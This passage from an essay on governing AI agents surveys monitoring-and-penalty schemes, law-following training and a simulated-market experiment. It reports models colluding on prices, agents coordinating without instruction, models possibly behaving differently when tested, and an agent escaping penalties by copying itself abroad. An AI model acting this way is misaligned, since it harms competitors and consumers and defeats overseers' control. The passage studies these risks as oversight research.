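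A similar doubt applies to the other experiments. A model that plays a president may be imitating thrillers about nuclear war, and it loses nothing if an imaginary city is destroyed. Small changes in the instructions can change what it does, and it may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The experiments still show that we cannot assume AI agents will cooperate, or that one model will behave like another. Outside such games, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that many agents had coordinated with one another without being told to.

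### Governing agents from outside

Some researchers would rather not rely on reciprocity at all. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (Osmond, 2026) describes Institutional AI, a proposal by Federico Pierucci and colleagues to place agents under public rules. The rules define statuses such as "normal" and "suspended" and specify which behaviour moves an agent between them. Monitors watch the agents, and the system restricts those that break the rules.

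The rules are supposed to make every breach unprofitable. If an agent would gain 100 by fixing prices with a competitor, and the monitors catch every breach, the penalty has to exceed 100. If they catch only one in five, it has to exceed 500.

Osmond also argues that this is easier than checking how all the agents might behave together. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, but they can share one set of rules. Whoever writes the rules still has to anticipate what those pairs might do, so this approach probably saves less work than it seems to.

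In January 2026, Pierucci and several colleagues tested whether monitoring and penalties would reduce collusion between language models running competing companies in a simulated market. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs without these measures and in 5.6 per cent with them. Just telling the models not to collude made no reliable difference. Similarly, most diplomats in New York started to obey the parking rules once the city could take their number plates.

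Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2025, which is to train AI agents to refuse to break the law even when their owners ask them to. If the training worked, an agent would obey the law without the threat of a penalty, and might do so even where no monitor could see it. Osmond doubts that capable models will follow such internal rules when the rules conflict with their goals. The two approaches can support each other, as conscience and police do among people.

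Both proposals rely on a common power. Someone has to write the rules, train the agents and restrict those that misbehave, so they are domestic analogies in Suganami's sense. They suit the present, when people can still do these things. In the market experiment, the agents could not switch off the monitor or leave. An agent that copied itself to a computer abroad would escape the penalty unless the government there enforced the same rules, which a rival in the AI race might refuse to do.
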